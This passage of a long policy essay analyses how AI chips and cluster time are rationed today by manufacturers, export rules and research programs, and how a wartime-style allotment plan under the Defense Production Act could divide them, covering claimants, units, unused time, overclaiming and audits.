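Some powers survive a lapse in the Act. The protection from lawsuits has no expiry date, and neither does the section that lets competing firms make agreements for national defense with some protection from antitrust law. Trump appears to have used that section in a memorandum on munitions dated June 11, 2026, since the finding quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump invokes defense production act, citing limited capacity, supply chains* follows the section's wording. The Act also lapsed from October 1990 to August 1991, before Congress backdated its renewal. The government fought the Gulf War during that lapse and used other laws to give military orders priority. Those laws would be a poor basis for allotting chips across the civilian economy.

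Some members of Congress want to narrow Title I before renewing it for longer. The DPA Modernization Act, a House bill introduced in February 2026, would extend the act by five years and add conditions for using Title I, according to the Congressional Research Service. Under the text published by the U.S. House of Representatives (2026), the president could control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market for one year, and for up to 180 more days after reporting to Congress that the extension was essential. The total, about six quarters, is shorter than the ten quarters of the wartime CMP or the eight of the Korean War plan.

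The pressure for limits comes partly from how widely presidents now use the rest of the act. In October 2026 the administration announced up to $150 million for oil refineries under Title III, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department to Use Defense Production Act Funding to Restart American Refinery* (2026). Grabow (2026), in *The Defense Production Act*, complains that presidents of both parties have turned a wartime law into a general tool for subsidizing favored industries. The proposed time limit would do little about subsidies, but it would greatly affect a plan for allotting chips, because companies order chips and build data centers years ahead, and many of those projects would outlast the government's authority to supply them.

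## How AI chips are allocated today

The makers of AI chips and their parts do most of the rationing, usually through contracts they sign years ahead. Governments steer some of the supply, mainly by limiting exports, but no American official divides the chips among companies as the WPB once divided steel.

### Who makes the chips

Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD design AI chips, but one contract manufacturer, TSMC, makes nearly all of them. Its factories are mostly in Taiwan. TSMC builds the processing circuits on silicon discs called wafers. In a later step called advanced packaging, it joins those circuits to stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which supplies them with data. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make most of the HBM, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), an overview by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes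 the most advanced machines for printing the circuits.

AI chips pass through even fewer firms than wartime metal did, but most of those firms are abroad, where orders under the Defense Production Act have no direct force.

The scarcest input has changed over time. In 2023 it was packaging. In 2025, Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together used more than 90 percent of the world's high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and of the main type of advanced packaging, but only about 12 percent of advanced wafers, according to Epoch AI's *AI chip supply chain constraints*. They could still get more wafers by outbidding phone makers, but for HBM and packaging they were mostly bidding against one another.

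By May 2026 wafers had become scarce too. *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, ranks wafers and memory as the tightest inputs and describes packaging as easing. The newest AI chips had moved to TSMC's 3-nanometer production lines, which were running near or above their planned capacity. But in September, *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight as AWS, MediaTek, TPU shift* (Chen, 2026) reported that packaging was still in short supply.

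Memory was probably the scarcest input by the end of 2026. In October, SK Hynix said customers were asking for more than twice as much high-bandwidth memory (HBM) as it could supply, and Samsung had already sold all the HBM it would make in 2027. A gigabyte of HBM takes three to four times as many wafers as a gigabyte of ordinary memory, so making more HBM for AI chips leaves much less memory for phones and computers.

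Manufacturers cannot expand quickly, because a new chip factory takes two to four years to build. TSMC and the big memory makers also invested less in 2023 and 2024 than in 2022, even though the AI boom had begun. Memory makers were wary of overcapacity because repeated gluts had reduced their industry from more than 20 significant producers in the 1990s to three. American manufacturers held back in 1940 and 1941 for a similar reason.

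In April 2026 TSMC's chief executive expected supply to catch up with demand in 2027. By October the company predicted that supply would be even tighter in 2027 than in 2026, according to *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"* (박, 2026), a report on its earnings call. Chip companies have an interest in telling investors that demand is strong, but TSMC is also spending $60 billion to $64 billion on plant and equipment this year and would lose money on that investment if demand disappeared.

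### Who owns them

By late 2025, the five largest designers had shipped about 20 million AI chips. Nvidia accounted for about half of the chips and more than 66 percent of the computing capacity. Epoch AI compares different chips by converting them into H100-equivalents, based on how many simple calculations each can do per second compared with Nvidia's H100. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reported that the world total in January was more than 15 million H100-equivalents.

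Epoch AI estimates that the computing capacity of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. At that rate, the most recent 12 months of sales make up about 60 percent of all capacity sold to date. A government that controlled only new chips would therefore control most of the world's AI computing capacity within about a year, if its controls covered every seller.

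Shipments of Google's own chips, called TPUs, are growing faster than average. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that Broadcom shipped Google about 800,000 in the third quarter of 2026. Together they had the capacity of 2 million H100s, twice the capacity shipped in the previous quarter. The same series shows that the growth rate depends on the measure used. In the year to mid-2026, capacity grew 2.6 times when measured in basic calculations but 4.6 times when measured by ability to run AI agents, because newer chips are better suited to running agents.

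Five companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*. Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?* reports that Google alone held about a quarter of the capacity sold since 2022, and that TPUs made up about three-quarters of Google's holdings.

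Companies often use AI chips that other companies own. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their computing from cloud companies. Google divides its own capacity among its AI laboratory, products such as search and advertising, and cloud customers that include Anthropic. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* could not establish which of these three uses is largest at the big owners. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* concludes that most of the world's capacity probably goes to users other than the leading AI developers, although OpenAI and Anthropic are increasing their shares.

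### How sellers ration

Unlike wartime copper, AI chips have no price ceiling, so rising prices partly determine who gets them. CNAS found that renting an H100 cost more in early 2026 than it had several years before, although older chips normally get cheaper. The hourly rent for a newer Nvidia chip, the B200, rose from about $4.40 in January to $5.04 in March. The price of some types of ordinary memory rose by more than 600 percent in 2025.

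Memory makers increasingly use long-term contracts rather than simply selling to the highest bidder each month. The Korea Daily's *memory semiconductor LTA* (2026) describes these contracts, which state how much the customer will buy, how much it must deposit and how the two sides will calculate the price. By late October, Samsung had signed contracts with 10 customers and was negotiating with 10 more. SK Hynix had signed with 14, typically for five years. SK Hynix lets prices move with the market within an agreed range.

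Ganglani (2026), in *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says*, reports that these contracts cover more than half of SK Hynix's capacity for 2027 and 2028. If the company completes the deals it is negotiating, it will have almost nothing left to sell through 2029.

Such a contract gives a buyer much of the certainty that a CMP allotment gave a shipyard. But a memory maker has little reason to consider whether one customer's project matters more than another's. A university or start-up that cannot pay a deposit or predict its needs years ahead has to compete for the remaining supply.

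TSMC favors customers with a long record of steady orders. CNAS reports that TSMC reserves capacity for companies such as Apple even when others would pay more, because it worries that demand for AI may not last. TSMC reportedly turned down requests from Nvidia and Broadcom for more capacity. Analysts lowered their forecast of Google's 2026 chip production from four million to three million, reportedly because Google could not get enough packaging. TSMC does adjust its allocations, and during 2026 it gave more 3-nanometer capacity to Amazon's chip designers.

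TSMC also tries to find out whether its customers need what they order. During the chip shortage that followed the COVID-19 pandemic, buyers ordered the same chips twice to make sure they got enough. Manufacturers expanded to meet these orders and ended up with too much capacity. TSMC now examines its customers' finances, data-center construction and power supply, and has sent a team to the United States to inspect progress. The WPB faced similarly inflated requests in 1943. TSMC probably has a stronger reason to catch them, since it would have to pay for any factory left unused.

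Nvidia reserves its suppliers' capacity for itself. *Nvidia is bankrolling AI accelerator supply chain buildout to reserve production capacity* (Uko, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the company announced billion-dollar deals with six suppliers of packaging, testing and other parts and services, which will provide extra capacity in 2027 and 2028. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia amassed $530 billion in financial guarantees to corner the AI market* reports that Nvidia's supply commitments rose by nearly $250 billion in one quarter, mostly for memory, and that this strategy keeps rivals from getting enough capacity.

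These deals increase the total supply, as the Defense Plant Corporation's advance orders for machine tools did, but they reserve much of the increase for Nvidia's own chips.

Nvidia has also used its discretion in choosing who gets finished chips. The Information's *Unpacking the Mystery of Getting Chip Allocation From Nvidia* reports that Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive until November 2026, closely watched how the company divided them among cloud providers. Sina's *有钱也不能把GPU全买走！黄仁勋宁可少赚钱* (2026) reports that Tobi Lütke, who runs the online-shopping company Shopify, said Huang personally reviewed large orders and kept some chips for small AI start-ups, even when he could have earned more from much larger companies. Lütke's account does not include the number of chips the start-ups received.

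Huang may also have had a commercial motive. Tangermann (2026), in *Jensen Huang Was Allegedly Making Graphics Cards Hard to Obtain on Purpose*, summarizes a Wall Street Journal report that Nvidia's chips had become too expensive even for major cloud companies, just as Nvidia was about to receive huge deliveries of wafers and memory. Huang responded by helping smaller cloud companies finance their purchases. Some commentators suspect that Nvidia made its chips look scarcer than they were to keep prices high.

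That suspicion is unproven, but it is consistent with the evidence of shortages at TSMC and the memory makers. A company that has reserved much of the world's memory can have more than it can sell at its chosen price while its competitors have too little. Order books alone would therefore be a poor guide to how scarce AI chips are. Officials would also need to know how many chips and parts each company had in stock.

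### How AI companies divide their computing

AI developers must divide their computing capacity among research, training new models and serving customers. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said in April 2026 that the most intense discussions inside the company were about how much computing each team would get. In March, Anthropic tightened its usage limits at peak hours. Developers can also raise prices, train smaller models or offer customers a lower-quality product, according to CNAS.

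Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent roughly $7 billion on computing in 2024, with about $5 billion going to research and development and about $2 billion to serving customers. Most of the research money paid for experiments, and only a small part paid for the final training of released models. The split may have changed since then, because OpenAI's business has grown greatly.

A developer cannot always move computing from one use to another. Cloud companies such as Microsoft run developers' models for their own customers. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* notes that a developer may not control the chips used for this and so cannot switch them to research. An outsider's estimate of a developer's total computing can change by 10 to 25 percent depending on how those chips are counted.

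### Export rules

The US government influences where AI chips go mainly by deciding which ones may be exported or sold to foreign buyers. Officials and legislators have tried several kinds of control since January 2025.

| Measure | Kind of control | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Country limits of January 2025 | Cap | Withdrawn in May 2025, before companies had to comply |
| GAIN AI Act | Priority for US buyers | Passed by the Senate in October 2025 but left out of the final defense bill |
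| Conditions on sales of H200 chips to China | Cap and protection for US buyers | Issued in January 2026 |
| License rule for data centers serving Chinese companies | Prohibition without a license | In effect since November 19, 2026 |

#### Country caps

In January 2025, the Biden administration issued a rule that sorted countries into three groups. It allowed the United States and 18 close allies to buy AI chips with few limits, and largely barred China, Russia and some other countries from buying them. Most other countries could each import roughly 50,000 advanced chips through 2027. Small orders did not count toward that cap, and approved companies could get separate limits.

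Unlike a CMP allotment, a cap of this kind gave no country a right to any chips. Poland could have had room for 50,000 chips under its cap while Nvidia had none to sell. The caps also did not have to add up to the available supply. On May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule, so no one can say how well the caps would have worked.

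#### Serving American buyers first

The GAIN AI Act, sponsored by Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, would have put American customers ahead of some foreign ones. Under the text described in Baker Botts' *“America First” for AI Chips*, a company seeking a license to export advanced chips would have had to certify that it had first offered them to American buyers, had no backlog of American orders, and did not expect the export to create one. Washington Technology's *AI export control bill passes Senate as NDAA amendment* (2025) adds that the company could not offer foreign customers a better price.

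The Senate passed the measure on October 9, 2025, as part of its annual defense bill. The White House opposed it. Akin Gump's *White House Pushes Back on GAIN AI Act* (2025) reports that David Sacks, the president's AI adviser, urged senators to drop it because the administration wanted American chips to spread around the world. The House version did not include the measure, and neither did the final version, as Nextgov/FCW's *Bill prioritizing American customers for AI chips not expected to make it* (2025) had predicted.

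Supporters said that the act was not an export ban, since companies could still sell abroad whatever Americans did not want, and Transformer's *What the GAIN AI Act could mean for chip exports* makes the same argument. This is true when chips are plentiful, but when American companies want every chip they can get, an exporter could rarely certify that it had no backlog, so the act might have blocked most of the sales it covered.

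Brookings' *Why the GAIN AI Act would undermine US AI preeminence* objects that foreign buyers would negotiate knowing an American company could take the chips at the last moment. CSIS's *The GAIN AI Act Will Undermine the Global Competitiveness of U.S. AI* criticizes the act for reviving features of the withdrawn country caps. The comparison is loose, because the caps limited how much a country could import, while the act would have determined who could buy first. But either measure could lead foreign customers to look for suppliers whose deliveries do not depend on the US government.

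The act would also have let sellers decide how to divide chips among buyers in the United States. An American start-up would have had priority over a Chinese company, but it could still have lost the chips to Microsoft.

#### Conditions on sales to China

In January 2026, the Commerce Department issued a rule that let companies apply to sell China the H200, an older but still powerful Nvidia chip. Exporters had to certify that the sales would not take manufacturing capacity away from American customers. The rule also limited shipments to half the volume that American customers bought.

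CNAS doubts that anyone could honestly make this certification, since the H200 needs some of the same scarce inputs as newer chips. The conflict is probably clearest for memory and packaging. It is less direct for wafers, because the H200 is made with an older process than Nvidia's newest chips, Vera Rubin.

In March 2026, while uncertainty about the rules was holding up H200 sales, Nvidia moved some of its TSMC capacity from the H200 to Vera Rubin, which OpenAI, Google and other American companies had ordered. This suggests that the two chips compete for capacity. Nvidia appears to have done this because it could not be sure of selling the H200s, so although the move helped American buyers, it is not evidence that the certification worked.

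#### Chips that Chinese companies use abroad

Chinese companies can also rent computing from data centers outside China, which lets them use advanced chips without importing them. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, the November 2026 rule requires a license for advanced AI chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. The rule therefore controls cluster time indirectly, through the chips. It took effect less than three weeks ago, too recently to measure its results.

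Smuggling weakens all of these controls. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. Its median estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of China's AI computing capacity. China also recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Errors in trade statistics could explain part of that difference, but Epoch AI considers it consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips.

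### How China directs its own chips

Export controls have made domestic AI chips important to China, but the country cannot make enough of them. Huawei, the main producer, accounted for roughly 6 percent of the AI chips that the world's largest designers sold in 2025. Its data center at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has only 7 percent of the computing capacity of the largest American one, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

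The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that the shortage had led Chinese officials to intervene in how SMIC, the country's largest contract chipmaker, distributed its output, and to give Huawei priority. Reuters reported the same month that officials had told data centers with state funding to use only Chinese AI chips, which probably increased competition for those chips.

The report about SMIC is evidence that officials influence which designers get manufacturing capacity, but not that they decide how many finished chips each AI developer receives. Priority at SMIC would let Huawei make more chips, but Huawei could still choose many of its customers. It is also unclear how much the intervention increased China's total output, because any capacity that SMIC gave to Huawei was unavailable to other Chinese designers.

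### Research computing by application

Some governments allot computing directly, but only to researchers and on a small scale. In the United States, the National Science Foundation started the National AI Research Resource as a pilot in January 2024. Researchers describe their project and the computing it needs. Reviewers assess the proposals, and successful applicants receive a stated amount of time on particular machines. Participation is voluntary, and the program has no power over commercial supply.

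CNAS reports that Congress approved $30 million to continue the program through fiscal year 2026, when the biggest technology companies were planning to invest about $690 billion. At the March rental price of $5.04 an hour per chip, $30 million would pay for about 680 B200 chips running all year. The program can offer more than this because companies and other agencies contribute computing, but rising rental prices reduce what its own money can buy. CNAS therefore wants Congress to increase the program's funding.

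Britain's AI Research Resource works in a similar way but relies more on government-funded machines. The largest, Isambard-AI in Bristol, has 5,448 Nvidia chips. Researchers apply for a number of chip-hours over a fixed period. Because the public already owns the machines, higher commercial rents do not immediately reduce the chip-hours available, though they make the machines more expensive to replace.

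Both programs give computing to people who might otherwise be unable to afford it. Their project lists don't measure how much research the programs added, because some recipients would have found chips elsewhere. Comparing applicants who narrowly won an allotment with those who narrowly missed one would give a better estimate.

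## How an allotment plan for chips and cluster time would work

Research programs such as the National AI Research Resource allot only a tiny part of the country's computing. A plan like the CMP would have to divide the supply among commercial users too. Officials would have to decide who could claim chips, in what units and for how long. The published proposals cover only some of these questions.

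### Proposals for state control of computing

In 2021, Baker suggested that the government might reserve capacity to make general-purpose chips, because companies were increasingly designing chips for particular products. He thought the government should use its allocation power only in emergencies, such as a war or a rival country's sudden breakthrough in AI. He wanted Congress to clarify the scope of this power before a crisis, and he expected opponents to argue in court that the power had lapsed through disuse.

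Dodge (2024) proposed in *Creating a Public Cloud through the Defense Production Act* that the government buy chips itself. It would use priority orders to get them ahead of other customers and put them in a public cloud, first for its own agencies and later for researchers and the public. The fund that pays for such purchases can carry no more than $750 million, not counting the current year's appropriations. At $30,000 for an Nvidia H100, the highest price Dodge gives, that would buy 25,000 chips, less than 0.2 percent of the capacity that chip makers had sold worldwide by January 2026. Dodge also warns that the purchases could displace important private users.

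*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024) explains that officials could ration computing more easily than data or algorithms because chips are countable, only a few firms make them, and their owners can stop others from using them. The paper considers two ways to slow AI progress by limiting chips. The first, a production quota, would raise prices without letting the government choose who got the chips. Under the second, a "compute reserve," the government would buy most or all of the leading chips at market prices, then sell them or rent out their use. In one illustration, the reserve reviews the risks every six months and fills only half of each order, holding back the rest for at least six more months.

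A reserve would probably need hundreds of billions of dollars a year. The government might recover much of this money, but the chips it held would lose value as better ones appeared. An allotment plan avoids this cost because private buyers still pay for the chips.

The most drastic version comes from *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario about the race to build superhuman AI. In August 2027 the White House prepares to use the DPA to take the data centers of lagging companies and give them to the leading developer, OpenBrain. In one of the two endings, the president effectively shuts down the advanced AI projects of five rivals that November and sells most of their computing to OpenBrain, raising its share of the world's capacity from 20 to 50 percent.

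A note in the scenario explains that this works because the rivals' leaders cooperate, accepting token payments and not suing in return for joining the merged project. The transfer is therefore closer to a forced merger than to the CMP, which left competing manufacturers in business. The scenario's estimate of what officials could not move is more useful. American companies have 70 percent of the world's capacity, but 20 of those 70 percentage points are in small clusters, serve critical purposes or are too hard to secure.

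Proposals from 2025 and 2026 mostly limit access to chips or attach conditions to it, and none of those described here would divide chips among competing American users. The House Select Committee on the CCP (2025) suggested capping China's total computing capacity at 10 percent of America's, counting both imported and Chinese-made chips. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) would use access to scarce chips to persuade developers to accept safety oversight. In February 2026 the Commerce Department circulated a draft rule that would have required even close allies to invest in American data centers before buying large quantities of chips, but it withdrew the draft on March 13, according to Reuters' *US Withdraws Plan to Further Burden Close Allies Wanting AI Chips* (2026). Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get* describes a scenario in which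 the government prioritizes power equipment for a single 7.4-gigawatt cluster.

### Chips compared with metals, components and machine tools

Steel leaves the supply once a shipyard builds it into a ship, but an AI chip can work for years. CNAS reports that Meta is extending the life of some older data centers because it cannot get new servers fast enough. In this respect, chips are more like wartime machine tools. The WPB's quotas covered new tools, but almost half of the tools the Manhattan District acquired were used. A plan that covered only new chips would miss a similar source of supply.

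Chips also resemble components such as ship turbines, because they are useless until the rest of the system is ready. A chip needs memory, network equipment, electricity and a building. If the building is late, the chip sits idle when another company could be using it.

Cluster time is more like the working hours of a valve factory, which the WPB assigned through production schedules, than like any metal.

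| | Metals | Machine tools | AI chips | Cluster time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After use | Part of a product | Still available | Still available | Gone |
| Storage | Possible | Possible | Possible, but newer chips reduce its value | Impossible |
| Substitutes | Often close within a grade and shape | Depend on the job | Depend on software, memory and network | Also depend on place and cluster size |
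| Quantity needed for a product | Fairly fixed | Varies with the production method | Changes with software | Changes with software |

Eberstadt controlled three metals and expected the demand for other inputs to follow, which is one idea that does carry over. *Quota Marketplace* (Sivan, Paes Leme and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google distributes several hundred thousand AI chips among its teams on a similar principle. The system puts a price only on the AI chips, then assigns ordinary processors, memory and disk space in proportion. This works because AI chips are the scarcest input for training models at Google. It would work less well for the whole country if electricity became the main limit again, as CNAS says it commonly was in 2024 and 2025.

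### New chips or installed clusters

Controlling only new chips would be much simpler than taking over the use of clusters that companies already run. How much controlling new chips would achieve depends on how fast chip sales are growing.

Suppose chip makers sell 100 units of computing capacity this year, and sales have been growing 2.5-fold a year, the rate Epoch AI estimates. They sold 40 units last year, 16 the year before, and so on. All sales to date add up to 100 ÷ (1 − 0.4), or about 167 units, so this year's sales are 60 percent of the total. For any growth factor *g*, the latest year's share is 1 − 1/*g*.

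The calculation ignores retired chips, and counting them would make the share higher. The result fits another Epoch AI estimate, that the world's stock of AI computing tripled in 2025, which would mean that chips added during the year made up about two-thirds of the stock by its end.

If the government started to control every new chip today, its share of total capacity would grow as follows:

| Time since controls began | Sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year | Sales stay at today's rate |
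|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 20% | 19% |
| 6 months | 37% | 31% |
| 1 year | 60% | 48% |
| 2 years | 84% | 65% |

Controls on new chips would therefore have little effect in a sudden emergency but a large one within a year or two. If a developer with a quarter of the world's capacity got no new chips for a year while sales kept growing, its share would fall to a tenth. Officials could change the balance among companies without touching existing clusters. These figures assume that the controls cover every seller worldwide, so an American plan would achieve less.

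The best design is probably to allot new chips, require reports on installed clusters, and consider existing capacity when judging claims. Under the PRP, officials subtracted a plant's metal stocks from its request. Doing the same with chips would punish companies that invested early, so officials might subtract only idle capacity. They could also set aside a small share of time on installed clusters for urgent needs.

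The plan would also need a minimum size below which buyers need no allotment, just as the CMP let firms buy small quantities of metal without one. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements, three of which would require licensing or monitoring for clusters above a set size. The lowest threshold is 16 H100s, and the other two are equivalent to roughly 100 and 1,000. These thresholds are meant to catch dangerous projects, which might be small. A plan for dividing the bulk of the supply could start nearer 1,000, provided it counted a company's subsidiaries together.

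### Claimants, units and periods

The CMP's claimants mostly represented government-funded programs. Most AI computing serves private customers, so the largest claims would come from businesses, and no existing agency knows their needs well. The Defense, Energy, Homeland Security and Health departments could each make claims for their own fields, and the National Science Foundation could represent researchers. Leading AI developers and other businesses would need separate offices to represent them, because a hospital software company could hardly compete with OpenAI for the same official's attention. Another office could represent allied countries. The Commerce Department already runs the priorities system and would be the natural choice to divide the supply, but unlike the WPB, it should not also represent a claimant.

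H100-equivalents would be a better unit than a count of chips, but they don't account for differences in memory and networking. A chip plan could also divide chips into a few classes, as the CMP divided each metal into categories. It could separate the newest chips from older ones, and Nvidia's chips from Google's, since programs written for one company's chips may need changes to run on the other's.

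These boundaries would shift over time, so officials would have to merge or redraw classes. Sivan and colleagues report that when Google introduced a chip that could partly replace an older type, few teams wanted it at first and its internal price was very low. The teams then adapted their work, and the price rose almost to that of the older chip.

Quarterly deliveries would suit new chips, but companies would need supply promised further ahead. Data centers take years to build, and *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) notes that developers plan the first stage of training months in advance and reserve hardware for it. As under the CMP, claimants could commit a falling percentage of their supply for later quarters, here up to two or three years ahead. Cluster time would need a shorter allotment period, perhaps a month, because projects change quickly.

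### The missing bill of materials

A more serious difficulty is that no document would show how many chips a company needs. A shipyard's bill of materials listed 1,000 tons of steel for an escort vessel, and another 500 tons would not have improved the ship. But an AI developer can nearly always use more computing, to train a better model or to serve more customers.

Changes in software also change how much chip time a given result requires. Suppose a developer claims 50 million chip-hours for a model, then finds a method that needs only 25 million. The developer could report the saving, as wartime contractors had to report design changes, but it would have a strong incentive to keep the time and train a larger model. CNAS finds that efficiency gains have not reduced total demand for computing.

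Officials could not safely assume that better software would make up for smaller allotments. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) points out that researchers need computing to test new methods, so restrictions may also slow the discovery of methods that need less of it. Officials would have to decide how much computing each purpose deserved, with less help from engineering data than the WPB had.

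### A quarter in which claims exceed supply

Suppose sellers can deliver chips equivalent to 1 million H100s in a quarter, and the claimants ask for 1.4 million. All the figures in this example are invented.

| Claimant | Request (thousand H100-equivalents) | Allotment |
|---|---|---|
| Defense | 100 | 90 |
| Energy | 80 | 60 |
| Homeland Security | 60 | 50 |
| Health | 40 | 30 |
| Research | 40 | 40 |
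| Allied countries | 180 | 110 |
| Leading AI developers | 550 | 380 |
| Other businesses | 350 | 240 |
| **Total** | **1,400** | **1,000** |

The office for leading developers has 380,000 to divide among three companies.

| Developer | Already uses (thousands) | Request | Allotment | New total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 250 | 130 | 1,130 |
| B | 500 | 200 | 150 | 650 |
| C | 100 | 100 | 100 | 200 |

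Developer C doubles its capacity, while A grows by 13 percent and remains by far the largest. Favoring the smallest company is a policy choice, and under the DPA officials would have to connect it to national defense.

Developer B rents its computing, so its allotment has to reach the companies that own the data centers:

1. B receives an allotment number for 150,000 H100-equivalents of a particular class. It passes 100,000 to one cloud company and 50,000 to another.
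2. Each new chip counts as four H100-equivalents, so the first cloud company can order 25,000 chips. It puts B's number on the order.
3. The cloud company shows that it will have power for only 20,000 chips that quarter. The right to the other 5,000 goes back to the claimant office, which gives it to a developer with a data center ready.
4. The cloud company installs the chips and reserves their time for B under a contract of, say, three years.

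The last step has no wartime parallel. A shipyard's allotment ended when the steel became part of a ship, but the cloud company will still own working chips when B's contract ends. The plan would have to state whether time on those chips then returned to the claimant or the cloud company could sell it. Letting the company sell it would be simpler, and by then newer chips would probably make up most of the supply.

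A cloud company with thousands of small customers could apply directly for chips through the office for other businesses, as makers of Class B products applied for metal. It could then divide the computing among its customers through usage limits. *Beyond Training* (2026) notes that Amazon, Google and Anthropic already publish such limits. Anthropic's ranged from 50 requests a minute in its first tier to 4,000 in its fourth. Companies could raise or lower these limits without new equipment.

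Without price ceilings or a subsidy, most of the researchers' allotment would go unused because they could not afford it. At Dodge's price, their 40,000 H100-equivalents could cost up to $1.2 billion, 40 times what Congress approved for the National AI Research Resource in fiscal year 2026.

### Unused time

Suppose a university group needs 10,000 connected chips for 30 days, before any new ones can arrive. That is 7.2 million chip-hours. If cloud companies run a million suitable chips, setting aside 1 percent of their time would supply that amount. But if they spread it evenly over 50 sites, the group would get 200 chips at each, which would be useless for a single large training run. One company would have to provide the whole block, and the others could take later turns.

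If the group started three days late, 720,000 chip-hours would be lost unless someone else used them, whereas steel could stay in the yard until it was needed. The plan would therefore need a waiting list of jobs that could start at short notice and stop when the user with the allotment was ready.

Google's experience suggests that this waste could be large. Managers there traditionally gave each team a fixed number of chips for three or six months. Sivan and colleagues found that in one large pool run this way, 75 percent of the chips were in use on average, but 33.5 of those 75 percentage points came from jobs running on spare chips without a planned claim to them. In a similar pool run as an internal market, 93 percent of the chips were in use, and such jobs accounted for about 6 percentage points.

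In the market, teams receive credits instead of chips. The system sets a new price for each type of chip about once a minute, so that demand matches supply. Suppose 100 chips are free, one team offers 60 credits, another offers 40, and each could use 80 chips. At a price of one credit per chip, the first team gets 60 chips and the second gets 40. If the first team's needs fall to 30 chips, the price drops to about 0.57 credits and the second team gets the other 70.

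Google's managers fix each business unit's total purchasing power, and the unit divides credits among its teams, much as the Navy divided its steel among shipyards. If a unit issues twice as many credits, each one buys half as much, so no unit can gain at the others' expense by issuing more. Wartime procurement officers, by contrast, could gain at each other's expense by raising their contractors' ratings.

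Sivan and colleagues work on the system they evaluate. They also compare two separate pools, so differences in the teams' work could explain part of the gap. The market suits training, which can pause and resume, better than services that customers use all day. Even inside one company, there was a shortage at the site a job needed in about 10 percent of cases, and in about 1 percent there were enough chips but not in the right connected shape. A government could not shift work among rival companies' data centers every minute, but it could run a market like Google's within the cluster time it had set aside.

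### Overclaiming and resale

Companies would have good reason to ask for too much, as claimants did in 1943 and chip buyers did after the COVID-19 pandemic. Officials could require a deposit and proof of a building and power supply, and check whether two developers had named the same data center in their claims. These checks would catch claims for chips that a company could not install, but not claims for chips that it could install but had only a low-value use for.

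Taking back unused allotments can backfire, because a company that expected to lose idle time could run unimportant jobs to keep its clusters busy. Sivan and colleagues instead want users to have a reason to give time up.

Trading chip time can make both sides better off. In an example adapted from their proof, two teams share two chips for two days. The first team's work is worth 1 per chip on Monday and almost nothing on Tuesday, and the second team's work is the reverse. If they split the chips equally each day, each team gets slightly more than 1. If the first team takes both chips on Monday and the second takes both on Tuesday, each gets 2. A system that records only chip-hours cannot find this improvement because it has no information about when each team most needs the chips.

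Selling allotments for cash would also move chips to people who valued them more. But a claimant could profit by asking for chips it never meant to use, and the richest developers could buy the allotments that officials had given to hospitals and universities. Letting claimants swap cluster time for other cluster time, or return it for credit in a later period, would keep much of the benefit with less temptation to overclaim.

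Companies could also evade the purpose of an allotment without selling anything. A developer that received chips for defending power grids could move its existing security work onto them, then use its old chips for a commercial model. Auditors would find the allotted chips doing the approved work, even though the allotment had increased commercial computing. CNAS describes a similar effect in China, where imported chips can free other chips for harmful users. To detect this shift, officials would have to look at all of a company's computing.

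### Reports, audits and metering hardware

Officials would need regular reports of how many chips each company held, where they were, how many hours they ran and for whom. Sastry and colleagues discuss a registry that would give every chip an identifier and record each transfer. Cloud companies already track chip-hours to bill their customers. With a registry and these billing records, officials could answer most questions about who had which chips and how much time they used.

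Finding out what the chips were doing is harder. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) presents outside estimates of how five leading developers divide their computing among research, training and serving customers. According to *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, developers probably track their computing closely, and the main difficulty would probably be sorting it into categories. Network traffic helps somewhat, since chips serving customers need a constant internet connection and chips training a model usually do not. But *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) warns that monitoring all computing would be more intrusive than looking only for large training runs.

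Some categories would remain disputed even with full access. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) models how a developer might divide its computing among safety research, other research and customers, with shares that change as AI reaches certain capabilities. In the model, a regulator concerned about catastrophe would shift computing from other research to safety and leave customers' share unchanged. An allotment could require the same shift. But some safety work also makes models more capable, so an auditor could confirm the hours spent on safety and still not know whether the requirement had served its purpose.

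Chips could also record their own use. Sastry and colleagues describe cryptographic logs that would let a developer prove to inspectors what it had run. CNAS recommends technology for verifying a chip's location, mainly to stop smuggling. Such hardware would add little at a commercial cloud that already sends its customers accurate bills. It would be more useful where a company runs its own chips and bills no outside customer, or where the chips are abroad. Most existing chips would lack it, but if every new chip had it, then at the growth rate above it would cover about 60 percent of capacity after a year.

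Sastry and colleagues warn that a regulator's collection of companies' plans would attract spies, and that staff moving between the regulator and a competitor could leak secrets. The WPB faced less of this risk because companies mostly reported tons of metal to it. A chip plan could reduce the risk by having companies routinely report only totals and keep project details on site for inspectors to examine.

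### Chips made or used abroad

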